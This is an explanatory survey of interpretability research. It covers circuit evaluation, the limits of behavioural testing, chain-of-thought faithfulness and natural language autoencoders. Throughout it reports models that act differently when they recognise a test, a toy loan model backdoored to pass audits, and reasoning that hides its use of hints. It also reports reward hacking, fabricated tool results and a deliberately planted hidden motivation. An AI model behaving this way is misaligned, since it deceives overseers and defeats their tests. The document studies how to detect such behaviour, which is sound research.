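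In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) respond to Sutter and colleagues by separating implementation from explanation. They compare the theorem to arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that almost any physical system implements almost any computation under a naive definition of implementation. They are willing to accept that a network implements every algorithm the theorem allows, because the translation gives control over the network's output. But they deny that all of these algorithms explain the network well. A good explanation should predict what the network will do with inputs nobody has tried, or after further training.

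They cite experiments in which variables found with linear translations helped predict a model's behaviour on variants of a task, such as judging whether a price lies between two numbers when the currency changes. The savings account fails this standard, and so does a translation that works only for familiar names.

### Ways to narrow the choice

Sutter and colleagues suggest restricting translations to linear ones when there is reason to think the network encodes the relevant information linearly. Otherwise, researchers have to trade accuracy against complexity, and there is no agreed way to do that. The restriction excludes the roundabout loan rule, but it still allows both the bonus algorithm and the allowance algorithm for each of A and B.

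*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends more varied interventions when several causes are each sufficient. In the model with two copies of income, the applicant still gets the loan when u1 is switched off and u2 stays on, so it can't be true that only u1 matters. The reverse test rules out the account that only u2 matters, which leaves the account that either unit is enough. But researchers don't always know in advance which interventions will separate the candidate explanations. In network B, no intervention on the hidden layer can separate the bonus and allowance algorithms, because they describe the same states in different coordinates.

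Preferring simpler accounts helps when a complicated one fits only because it is flexible. It doesn't help us choose between u1 and u2, because swapping them leaves the model unchanged and they are equally simple by any measure that treats them alike.

Researchers can also accept several accounts. Sun and Toneva define interpretations relative to a level of detail, and under their definition a circuit must have more than one interpretation. At the most detailed level, every circuit is a correct but useless interpretation of itself. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that researchers may choose their question, the permitted form of answer and the measure of error, but that once they have chosen, the best answer is objective. If several answers tie, researchers should report all of them.

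This is a good solution for the bonus and the allowance, because an engineer can choose whichever description suits the planned change. It doesn't work for income and savings in the forum puzzle, because the two accounts lead to different predictions about someone who might apply tomorrow.

### Axioms for a mechanistic interpretation

Interchange interventions compare outputs, so they don't directly check whether the network's intermediate steps match the algorithm's. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, propose axioms that check both. They divide the network and its interpretation into the same number of steps. One function, α, translates the network's numbers into the interpretation's symbols, and another, γ, translates symbols back into numbers. Four axioms must hold for every step, with an error rate of at most ε over the inputs of interest:

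- Prefix equivalence: after running both from the start up to this step, the network's translated state equals the interpretation's state.
- Component equivalence: if the interpretation's step starts from the network's actual translated state, it gives the same result as the network's step.
- Prefix replaceability: if the interpretation does everything up to this step and the network does the rest, the final output stays the same.
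- Component replaceability: if the interpretation does only this step, the final output stays the same.

Testing each step separately isn't enough, because small errors can build up over several steps.

Palumbo and colleagues tried the axioms on a small network, built like a language model, that decides whether a logical formula can be true. Each formula combined ten conditions, such as "x0 is true or x2 is false", on up to five true/false variables. In their interpretation, the first part of the network reads the conditions, and 34 neurons in the second part test different assignments of true and false to the variables. On this reading, the network outputs "satisfiable" if any of these neurons is strongly active.

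The 34 neurons were described in two ways. In the simpler description, a neuron becomes active if the formula holds under at least one assignment on that neuron's list. The more complex description uses a decision tree for each neuron, which can also represent assignments that reduce its activity.

| Test (95% upper bounds on the error rate) | Simple lists | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted neuron activity differs from the network's | 30.9% | 18.2% |
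| Output changes when the interpretation replaces the network up to this point | 0.29% | 1.28% |

The decision trees describe the neurons better, but the simple lists are better at preserving the output. Testing the axioms shows this difference but not which version is the mechanism. Both results in the second row depended on giving active neurons an artificially high value when translating back into numbers. Without this adjustment, the output changed for up to 13.5% of formulas with the lists and 24.9% with the trees.

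The second case was a network that adds numbers modulo 113 by a method based on angles, like the clock algorithm. The published interpretation satisfied the axioms with an error rate below 0.04%. For that result, Palumbo and colleagues treated two intermediate states as equal if they had the same effect on the later steps. When they instead compared the numbers in the middle step, rounded to one decimal place, the bound on the error rate rose to 100%. Whether an interpretation satisfies the axioms therefore depends on which internal differences count, much as a sufficient reason depends on which outputs count as the same. Palumbo and colleagues regard their axioms as necessary but perhaps not sufficient.

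### Stating what a claim estimates

Because the tests leave choices open, *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) asks researchers to state three things. The estimand is the exact quantity that would answer the question. The intervention class is the set of changes the claim covers. The equivalence class is the set of hypotheses the evidence cannot distinguish.

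For the *Lion King* question, the estimand could be the change in the logit difference between "Scar" and "Simba" when 12 named neurons take their values from the first-step question. The intervention class would be patches of that kind, and the equivalence class would include every other group of neurons with the same effect. Yavuz's experiment supports a claim stated this way, but not the claim that "these neurons are the mechanism", which implies that they are necessary and unique.

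Joshi and colleagues distinguish evidence of correlation, of the average effect of an intervention, and of what would have happened to a particular input under a different intervention. They examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that readers could take about half of them to mean something stronger than the evidence showed, often because of verbs such as "encodes". They blame the young field's unsettled vocabulary more than unreliable findings. Careful wording doesn't reduce the number of mechanisms that fit the evidence, but it keeps readers from assuming that the reported mechanism is the only one.

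### What completeness means for a circuit

For attributions, completeness means that the shares add up to the change in the score. For circuits, researchers usually report how much of the model's behaviour the circuit recovers when everything else is disabled. With a score M and a baseline, that is

share recovered = (M of the circuit − M of the baseline) / (M of the full model − M of the baseline)

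Removing the hidden unit from network A leaves a circuit that we can test on the applicant with both income and savings, against a baseline of neither. The circuit raises the margin from −1 to 1 and the full network raises it from −1 to 5, so the circuit recovers 2/6, or 33%, of the increase. The circuit also makes the right decision for all four applicants. It is therefore a third complete as an explanation of this applicant's score and fully complete as an explanation of the decisions.

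The share also depends on what counts as part of the circuit. Makou and colleagues compared keeping only the connections the search selected with keeping every outgoing connection of the selected components. The second method raised the apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

Even an accurately measured share doesn't show what a component contributes. In another of Yavuz's experiments, setting 12 selected neurons to zero lowered a model's preference for the right capital city by 27%, while doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' values with those from questions about other countries also had almost no effect. Their activity was nearly the same for every question, so they probably carried a signal that the model needs for all such questions rather than information about the particular city.

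In an attribution graph, a large remainder in the error terms corresponds to a low share. A smaller remainder would leave less room for unknown mechanisms, but two replacement models with similar remainders can still give different graphs.

Attributions that satisfy completeness divide a single total, so credit that goes to one feature can't also go to another. Circuit shares can add up to more than 100%. In the model with two copies of income, the circuit through u1 recovers 100% of every margin, and so does the circuit through u2. An engineer who deletes u1 because its circuit recovers 100% of the behaviour therefore won't change which applicants the bank approves. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) looks for similar structures, which it calls OR gates, in the circuit for the task with Mary and John, and finds that they mostly connect parts in nearby layers.

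## What outputs and stated reasons reveal about misaligned reasoning

Suppose two language models answer the same medical question correctly. The first model works out what is true and tells the user. The second works out which answer an automated grader will mark highest, which in this case is the true one. The second model is doing misaligned reasoning, which means reasoning towards an output on grounds or goals that the developers would reject, whether or not the output looks acceptable.

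The two models make the same decision here, and their scores may match too. Their decisions would differ if the grader's answer key were wrong.

### A dilemma about looking inside

People who want to search a model's internals for misaligned reasoning face a dilemma, because the search seems unnecessary whether or not the reasoning changes the model's outputs. If two models give the same outputs on every possible input, any internal difference between them never does any harm. If their outputs differ on some input, running both models on that input would show the difference.

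The first half resembles the reasoning behind implementation invariance and has the same gap, because two networks with equal outputs can produce different outputs after retraining. The second half assumes that somebody tries the right input. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible prompts of 100 tokens, and testers can try only a tiny fraction of them. Internal evidence is therefore useful for judging how a model would behave on inputs that nobody has tried.

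The loan model can illustrate this with one more input. Let x3 be 1 if an application carries an auditor's stamp and 0 if it doesn't, and suppose a supplier sells the bank this version:

z = −1 + 2·x1 + 4·ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) − 3·ReLU(x1 − x3)

| Applicant (income, savings) | Original margin | New margin, stamped | New margin, unstamped |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| (1,0) | 1 | 1 | −2 |
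| (0,1) | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| (1,1) | 5 | 5 | 2 |

The auditors test all four kinds of applicant, and the new model gives each the original margin. But it rejects ordinary customers who have an income and no savings. An auditor who could read the weights would find the last term without running any unstamped applications.

Trained language models can also agree on a set of tests while differing internally. Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea (2026), in *The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models*, had models play 144 simple two-player games. They compared a base version of Qwen2.5 with a version further trained to follow instructions. The two made almost identical choices, and in both the researchers could read from the internal activity which action the payoffs favoured.

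After the researchers controlled for the payoffs, the strength of this internal signal helped predict the choice only in the instruction-trained version. There, a signal one standard deviation stronger was associated with choosing the action that game theory recommends about 5 percentage points more often. This result doesn't show that either version is misaligned, or identify a game in which the two would choose differently. But a tester who looked only at the choices would have had little reason to suspect any difference between them.

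### What behavioural tests cannot separate

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, turns this problem into a theorem. A hypothesis θ, in this setting, is a complete account of how a model would act in any interaction. It gives the probability π_θ(a | h, z) of each action a, given the history h of the interaction so far and any signal z that the model is under test. The theorem has three assumptions:

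- The tests cover only a finite set of histories.
- The hypotheses under consideration include models whose behaviour depends on the signal z.
- Two of the hypotheses, θ and θ′, agree on every tested history and differ on some untested one.

The probability of observing a history during the tests is the product of the probabilities of the evaluator's inputs and the probabilities of the model's actions, averaged over the possible signals. The input probabilities don't depend on the hypothesis, and the action probabilities are equal for θ and θ′ by assumption. Both hypotheses therefore give every possible test record the same probability, so no rule for reading the record can distinguish them.

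The conclusion follows almost directly from the third assumption, that two such hypotheses exist, whether or not the model can recognise a test. The second assumption makes the third more worrying, because a model that recognises tests can behave well in all of them, so adding more tests of the same recognisable kind doesn't help.

Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with two simulated agents that have to cross a grid containing lava. The bridge always has visible guardrails in the test layouts, but only half the time in the layouts that represent real use. One agent avoids lava regardless of the guardrails, while the other takes a risky shortcut when there are few. Over 100,000 test runs each, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. In the layouts that represent real use, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.4%.

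Santos-Grueiro also trained a real model, a small version of Llama 3.2, to behave this way. From about 1,500 examples, it learned to output a label meaning "refuse" when its instructions announced an evaluation and a label meaning "comply" when they announced deployment. It did so perfectly on new prompts. Santos-Grueiro then reworded the announcements and tested 2,880 cases. The model chose the intended label in only 15.9% of them and produced neither label in two thirds. A tester who varied the wording would have noticed that something was wrong.

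Santos-Grueiro treats the ease of this training as a reply to people who expect training to favour simple, consistent behaviour. I think it is a weak reply, because the experiment shows that a model can learn to switch when someone trains it to, but not how often ordinary training would have that result.

More encouragingly, the paper shows that a model's behavior can differ less between testing and use when its observations reveal less about whether it is being tested. Let I be the mutual information between what the model observes and whether it is under test, which is 0 if the observations give no clue. The probability of any action can then differ between testing and use by at most √(2I). If I is 0.02 (in natural units), the limit is 0.2. A model that never misbehaves in tests could still misbehave in a fifth of real cases, but the result gives testers a reason to make their tests resemble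 ordinary use.

The other remedy is to record internal states as well as actions. By Santos-Grueiro's sufficient condition, such records can separate two hypotheses if, on some tested history, the hypotheses imply different distributions of internal states:

P(s | h, z, θ) ≠ P(s | h, z, θ′)

where s is the internal state. The condition requires a difference that shows up during the tests, and the stamped loan model doesn't provide one. Its extra hidden unit, ReLU(x1 − x3), is 0 for every stamped application, so auditors who recorded its activity would see only an idle unit.

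The supplier could have built the same function differently. The identity that turned network A into network B also turns the last term into −3·x1 + 3·x3 − 3·ReLU(x3 − x1). All eight margins stay the same, but the hidden unit is now active for stamped applicants without an income, and the auditors' recordings would show that activity. Whether recordings help can therefore depend on how the function is implemented. For the first version, the auditors would have to read the weights or intervene, for example by removing the stamp's influence inside the network.

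When recordings differ, someone still has to work out which of the two models is misaligned. Santos-Grueiro does not claim that current methods can do this reliably, and still considers behavioural tests indispensable for finding failures.

### Stated reasoning as output and as report

Many language models write a chain of thought before they answer, which seems to offer a way around the problem. If the second model in the medical example wrote "the grader will expect this answer", its developers would not need to examine its internals.

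People treat a chain of thought as a report on the model's mechanism, and that report can be true or false. Santos-Grueiro's theorem applies to a chain of thought as it does to any other output, because a model that behaves well only when tested could also write innocent reasoning only when tested.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets four conditions for a faithful report. The written steps must matter to the answer, the answer must depend on the steps and not on something else, the steps must include every critical cause, and the reasoning must be sound. The paper relaxes the last condition because a model can reason badly and report that reasoning accurately. A chain of thought doesn't have to describe every internal calculation.

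They also sort failures by the evidence that would reveal them. Some are visible in the text, as when a model calculates a triangle's longest side as 16 and a few lines later uses the correct value, 13, without mentioning a correction. Testers can find others by changing the prompt and comparing the answers. The hardest to find are shortcuts behind a coherent text, which only internal evidence reveals. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku used parallel paths to add 36 and 59 while describing the method taught in school.

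Researchers often skip these checks. Barez and colleagues had a language model classify 1,000 chain-of-thought papers from 2024 and 2025. In 217 of them, a central method or a safety argument relied on the written reasoning as an account of what the model was doing. The same was true of 14 of the 35 medical papers.

### Planting a hint

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen and others, 2025) describes the best-known test of faithfulness, in which models answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to one of the answers. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had presumably influenced it, and a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint. The main result, as reported in *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), was that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had changed its answer 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. When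 models could earn rewards in training by exploiting such hints, they mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the experiment on 12 models with publicly available weights, most of them newer than the two in the original study. Each model answered 498 questions, first without a hint and then with each of six kinds of hint, all pointing to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the chain of thought acknowledged relying on the hint in 69.7% of these cases, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The number of parameters a model used per token hardly predicted how often it acknowledged the hint.

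The results depended on both the kind of hint and the method of judging. Young's second method counted any keyword match as an acknowledgement and sent the remaining cases to three other language models.

| What the hint claimed | Acknowledged, by Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, by keywords and three judges |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
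| The question's metadata lists this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The sixth kind, which moved the target answer to first place, rarely changed an answer. The result in the professor's row depends heavily on the definition. Nearly all the chains of thought mentioned the professor, but the stricter judge found that only about half gave the professor's opinion as a reason for the answer. If a model writes "the professor says C, but let me check" and then argues for C, it has mentioned the hint without disclosing that the hint influenced its answer.

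DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this study and 39% in the original. Young suggests that the scores differ because the new hints were more explicit, the new judge's criteria were broader, and the model may have changed between the studies. With that much variation, a single faithfulness percentage means little. All 12 models date from early 2026 or before, so the rates may not apply to the strongest models of late 2026.

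The design also tests only for influences that the researchers planted. Some answers would change after any alteration to the prompt, and about a third of those would change to the hinted option by chance. Barez and colleagues cite a warning that such tests can overstate unfaithfulness, though they consider any notable amount of unfaithfulness dangerous.

Which text the monitor reads also matters. Reasoning models produce a long passage of "thinking" and then a separate answer for the user. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched both texts for words related to the hint in 10,506 cases where the model had given the hinted wrong answer. The words appeared only in the thinking in 55.4% of cases, in both texts in 32.4%, and in neither in 11.8%. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B used them in its thinking 93% of the time but never in its answer.

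Keyword counts are rough, because the lists included ordinary words such as "pattern" and "source" and would miss paraphrases. But the gap is too wide for these flaws to explain all of it. Someone who reads only the explanation addressed to the user will miss most of what the thinking reveals.

### When the written reasoning does the work

The hint experiments use questions that a model can often answer without writing anything down. On harder problems there is reason to expect the text to matter more. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, a guide for researchers, give the theoretical argument. They define reasoning as a search in which each step depends on the result of the previous one:

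s1 = f1(x), s2 = f2(s1), and so on, until some s_k meets the goal

The number of steps, k, depends on the problem, but a language model passes its input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. It therefore can't carry out a search of unlimited length in a single pass. If it writes down intermediate results, it can read them in the next pass and continue. In an idealised model, this is enough to carry out any computation with as many steps as there are written tokens.

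Nwadike and colleagues conclude that researchers should judge a model's reasoning by its written steps as well as its final answers, because a right answer may come from memory. For monitoring, the argument implies that a model can't hide all of a sufficiently long calculation. But the model may not be using the words with their ordinary meaning. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites a proposal to treat the chain of thought as external storage for the computation rather than as communication. It also cites findings that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well, and that models can keep writing long after they have settled on an answer.

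Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested whether difficulty makes the text matter more. They took questions that a model had answered correctly, changed one step of its reasoning to something false, deleted everything after that step and had the model continue. If the text does causal work, the error should often carry through to the final answer. For Gemma-2-9B, a model small enough to run on one processor, the results were:

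| Questions | Usual accuracy | Error reached the answer |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| General knowledge | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The comparison isn't quite fair, because the errors in mathematics were altered numbers or operations and the others were false statements. Jia and Mu therefore tested the missing combinations, and difficulty mattered far more than the kind of error. False statements in school mathematics reached the answer 6.5% of the time, while altered numbers in hard multistep arithmetic did so 64.5% of the time.

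A low rate doesn't always mean that the model ignored its text. It may have read the false step and corrected it, and a model derived from DeepSeek-R1 and trained in reasoning passed on fewer errors overall. Jia and Mu could not reliably separate ignored errors from corrected ones. The share of harmless errors judged to have been ignored ranged from 4% to 89%, depending on how they worded the instructions to the judging model.

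Difficulty can also have the opposite effect. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) gave two models chains of two to six lookups and patched their internal activity to see whether the answer changed as the written steps predicted. For the smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, the proportion of answers that changed as predicted fell from 68% with two lookups to 30% with six. For the larger model, it stayed roughly level. They also compared patching with the usual method of editing the text. On the same items, editing gave a faithfulness rate of 88.2%, 11.4 percentage points higher than patching.

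### Separating content from format

Editing a chain of thought changes what it says, but it can also disrupt the model's usual format for reasoning. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) measured the two effects separately. They had Qwen3-8B follow a group conversation and decide whether to speak or stay silent. When it reasoned first, it interrupted in 23% of the moments that called for silence. Without reasoning, it spoke almost every time, including in 99% of the moments that called for silence.

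They compared the model's decisions after full reasoning with its decisions under two alterations. When they cut the reasoning off halfway, 27.7% of the decisions changed. When they replaced the reasoning with neutral text of the same length, 40.3% changed. Nearly all the changes were towards speaking, which is what the model does when it doesn't reason at all. Much of the effect therefore came from disturbing the format, so the 27.7% figure alone is not good evidence that the second half of the reasoning was important. The 12.6-point difference between the two results is the better measure of the content's effect, since it shows how far half of the real reasoning held the model to its original decisions.

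Mendi and Bent also trained the model with a bonus for correct decisions that changed when they cut its reasoning short. The model's decisions did not become more dependent on the content of the reasoning. A model can earn that bonus by becoming more sensitive to whether reasoning is present, regardless of its content.

They then looked for the decision in the model's internal activity. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a simple classifier scored between 0.64 and 0.68 up to three quarters of the way through the reasoning, hardly better than one given only the conversation (0.63). At the end it scored 0.98. The decision seems to form late, which is evidence against the idea that the model decides first and then writes a justification. The 0.98 may be inflated, because by then the classifier could be detecting a conclusion the model had just written.

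The choice of target mattered here too. Mendi and Bent could not use the probability of the decision to measure how much each reasoning step contributed, because that probability was close to 1 whether the reasoning was intact, corrupted or missing. By that measure, the reasoning would seem to contribute nothing, even though removing it changed many of the decisions.

Better controls don't remove every ambiguity. *SIFT* (Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues, 2026) proves that no verdict based on responses to a test's interventions can distinguish a model that uses its written reasoning from one that doesn't if both would respond identically to every intervention. This is Santos-Grueiro's argument applied to edits of the reasoning, and the remedy is again a wider set of interventions or internal evidence. Random variation between runs is a more basic problem in practice. In *SIFT*, it caused over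 80% of the instability in the verdicts of faithfulness detectors.

### What a change in the answer can catch

The hint experiments include a test that doesn't rely on the chain of thought. Researchers compare the model's answers with and without the hint, and if the answer changes, the hint is a contrastive reason for the decision. In Young's study, models switched to the hinted answer in an average of 20% to 45% of hinted runs, depending on the model. The comparison detected these switches equally well when the reasoning didn't mention the hint.

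The grader hints closely resemble the medical example. In 2,829 cases, a model abandoned its own answer for a wrong one that the grader supposedly expected. Those cases are visible because Young made the grader's key wrong. If the key is right, pleasing the grader and helping the user lead to the same answer, and the stated reasons may not show which one the model was trying to do. Young cites a study of 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

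Explanations of the score can reveal influences too weak to change the decision. For the loan applicant with both income and savings, removing the auditor's stamp lowers the margin from 5 to 2 but doesn't change the decision. An attribution can also show that the score depends on the stamp, if its baseline allows it. For example, a stamped applicant with an income but no savings has a margin of 1. That is 2 points higher than the margin of a baseline applicant with no stamp, income or savings, and Shapley values attribute 1.5 of those points to the stamp. If the baseline applicant has a stamp but neither income nor savings, Shapley values attribute nothing to the stamp, because both applicants have one.

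A sufficient reason does better in this case. The only sufficient reason for approving that applicant is {income, stamp}, because the model would reject someone with an income but neither savings nor a stamp. An auditor who asked for a proven explanation of one stamped approval would learn about the stamp, even if nobody had submitted an unstamped application. The explanation is still of the decision, but the solver derives it from the model's weights, so it covers inputs that the tests left out. No comparable proof is available for a large language model, so testers have to choose which cues to vary and can miss one that nobody thought of.

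## Whether a description of an internal state explains it

Testers who don't know which cue to vary can look inside the model for signs of what influenced it. A common tool is the probe, a simple classifier trained to read one piece of information from an activation, the list of numbers at one layer and one position in the text. Barez and colleagues note that by 2019 probes had found many kinds of information in activations. They warn that researchers still have to consider carefully what the presence of information in a network implies.

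In the loan model, an engineer could give network A a second hidden unit that copies the savings input and has an outgoing weight of 0. With a probe on this unit, the engineer could identify perfectly who has savings, although the unit doesn't affect any margin. The original hidden unit does affect the margin, but its content still doesn't explain the decision. For the applicant with both income and savings, its value is 1, and "this applicant has both" describes that value correctly. But the unit only adds 4 points to a margin that was high enough without them.

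### Turning an activation into text and back

A probe answers one question that somebody chose in advance. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) instead writes a free description of an activation in English. Researchers at Anthropic introduced the method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, describe how it works:

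1. Run a text through the model under study and record the activation h at one position, in a layer about two thirds of the way through the network.
2. Insert h into a copy of the model, the verbaliser, at the point where the numbers for a word would normally enter. A fixed prompt asks what h means, and the verbaliser writes four or five short fragments.
3. Give those fragments, and nothing else, to the reconstructor, another copy of the model that stops at the layer h came from. Its own activation, after a learned adjustment, is the reconstruction ĥ.
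4. Train both copies to make the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖² smaller.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by trial and error; it cannot use regression because its weights affect the reconstruction error only through words it samples at random. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained a version for the small open model Qwen3-8B. Their verbaliser writes eight descriptions of each activation, and training makes the ones with smaller reconstruction errors more likely.

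Nothing in the squared error requires readable English. The verbaliser could quote the original passage word for word, or develop a code that only the reconstructor can read. According to Šekrst and Geld, two additions keep the text readable. Before the joint training, both copies learn from examples that pair an activation with Claude's summary of the text leading up to it. (Training that started from exact copies of the model was unstable.) During the joint training, a penalty discourages the verbaliser from drifting away from the style it learned at the start. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence

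Σ_w p(w) · log(p(w) / q(w))

where p(w) is the probability the verbaliser now gives to the next word w, and q(w) is the probability it gave before the joint training.

The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. An FVE of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and an FVE of 0 means that the reconstructor does no better than always returning the average. The NLAs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 0.6 to 0.8.

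Network A's hidden unit has the values 0, 0, 0 and 1 for the four applicants. If the text states whether the applicant has both income and savings, the reconstructor can recover every value, and the FVE is 1. If the text states only whether the applicant has an income, the best guess is 0.5 for applicants with one and 0 for the others, and the FVE is 1/3. Training would therefore favour the first text, which describes the unit, over the second, which gives the whole reason for the loan decision.

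### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld object that successful reconstruction shows only that a text has enough information to identify the activation, not that it correctly describes what the activation does. They imagine a description that first says the state responds to apologetic words such as "sorry", then says the model is choosing to break bad news gently. If the first part is enough for the reconstruction, deleting the second wouldn't lower the score. Replacing the second part with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only by as much as the new words shifted the reconstruction.

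The same can happen with the loan model. The reconstruction stays perfect if "this applicant has both" is followed by the false claim "which is why the model approved the loan" or the true claim "which raises the margin by 4". Switching off the hidden unit would show which claim is true, because the margin falls by 4 and the applicant still gets the loan.

Denamganaï (2026) proves a more general version in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*. If the verbaliser consistently swaps the meanings of words, writing "neither" when the applicant has both and "both" when the applicant has neither, and the reconstructor learns to swap them back, every reconstruction score stays the same, but anyone who reads the text as ordinary English gets it wrong. So no reconstruction score can guarantee what a reader will learn. The readability penalty makes such a code less likely, but it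 doesn't change what the score measures.

In practice the score has some connection with truth. Šekrst and Geld report that when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues removed single claims about the input text from NLA descriptions, the error rose more if the claim was true than if it was false. But removing a false claim also raised the error more if the claim was related to the text than if it was unrelated. Both results would be expected if closer claims score better and true claims are the closest on average. The trends were noisy, the rate of invented details stayed flat during training, and the experiment did not cover claims about the model's own reasoning.

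Denamganaï also tested how much a reader can learn about a conversation from the NLA's text. For 96 conversations with Qwen2.5-7B, one language model wrote short true statements about each conversation and false versions that changed one or two details. A second language model then tried to pick out the true statement. Using only the NLA's text, it ranked the true statement above a statement about another conversation 86% of the time. The test with the altered versions was scored on a scale where 0% is the second model's score with a text from the wrong conversation and 100% is a perfect score. The NLA's text scored 12% and the transcript scored 99.7%. For Gemma-3-12B, the NLA's text scored 26%.

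The comparison is harsh, because each NLA text described a single activation near the end of a conversation, which need not contain every earlier detail. But a safety auditor who reads one such text also has a description of only one activation, and anyone could check these facts against the transcript.

### Editing the description

Interventions offer better evidence than reconstruction. When Claude completes a rhyming couplet, the NLA's text at the end of the first line mentions a plan to end the next line with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in this text and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They used the difference between the two reconstructions to steer the model, which then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time.

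They made a similar edit in a simple test where the model could exploit its reward, changing "even numbers are rewarded" to "penalized", and the model's outputs changed too. They think the NLA revealed a belief the model held before it chose. Šekrst and Geld think a weaker reading is possible. The difference between the two reconstructions carries the content of the edit into the model, which may then respond as it would if the same content were in its prompt. On this reading, the state influences the choice, but it could be a belief, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs.

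The rhyme result is easier to defend on the weaker reading. Here, "the model plans to end on rabbit" means little more than that a state at the end of one line influences the last word of the next, and the experiment tested this by changing that state. The experiment can't support the stronger claim that "the model believes" something.

The difference matters most when NLAs are used to find out whether a model suspects it is being tested, a use that Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents as important. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, NLA texts showed signs of this suspicion 16% of the time, although Claude never mentioned it. The rate was 26% of problems on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and below 1% in real conversations. Steering the model and making the prompts more realistic also changed the measure in the expected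 direction. Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and real use. But a state that responds to artificial prompts or a benchmark's format would pass the same checks without being a belief about tests.

Anthropic acknowledges that NLAs invent details and advises reading them for recurring themes, then confirming any finding by another method. A text can be a good lead even if half its sentences are wrong. In one trial, AI auditors investigated a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that Anthropic had trained to have a hidden motivation, which produced odd habits such as adding chocolate to every recipe. Without access to the training data, auditors with NLAs identified the motivation 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for auditors with other tools.

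Anthropic could score that trial because it had planted the motivation. Šekrst and Geld point out that nobody knows the true motivation of a real model suspected of deception, so the advice to confirm findings is hardest to follow in the cases where it matters most. They propose reporting claims about what a state is separately from claims about what it does. A claim about what a state does would count as a hypothesis until someone had edited the claim, checked that the reconstruction changed, and steered the model with the difference.

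### Facts about the text and facts about the model's behaviour

Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, present good evidence that NLA descriptions do more than paraphrase the transcript. They fine-tuned copies of four models to conceal a word, "moon", "ship" or "snow", and gave the copies identical prompts that contained none of these words. The descriptions mentioned a copy's own word at 12% to 25% of positions and another copy's word at no more than 2.8%. Since the prompts were identical, the difference must have come from the activations.

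Bazzani and Mossing built three tests of which kinds of hidden information an NLA can reveal. The first concerns latent knowledge, which a model has but can't or won't report. Qwen3-8B had to guess a blogger's age group, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's author. It guessed once from the text and once from NLA descriptions of four to eight of its own activations as it read the text. It did better from the descriptions for almost all of the 32 wordings of the question. The benefit may be smaller for stronger models, since Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the text alone than Qwen3-8B.

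The second test concerns fabrication. The researchers gave Qwen3-8B clerical tasks that it couldn't complete because a tool was broken, and kept the cases where it invented a result without disclosing it. A judge then checked whether the NLA texts contained phrases such as "mock license records". The judge wrongly flagged only about 1% of texts from honest transcripts. Scores varied too much between training runs to compare versions of the NLA, but averaging activations over a longer passage helped until the passage extended beyond the invented part.

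In the third test, a judge had to decide from the NLA's description of an activation whether a hint had caused a wrong answer. Qwen3-8B saw 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct option marked by a black square, followed by one with a wrong option marked. The NLA described the activation at the last square. As in Young's experiments, comparing the model's answers with and without the hint showed whether the hint had caused the mistake.

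An earlier test used similar questions to check whether NLA texts state that the square marks correct answers. Bazzani and Mossing stress that this is a fact about the text, while their own test concerns the model's counterfactual behaviour, meaning what it would have done if the prompt had been different.

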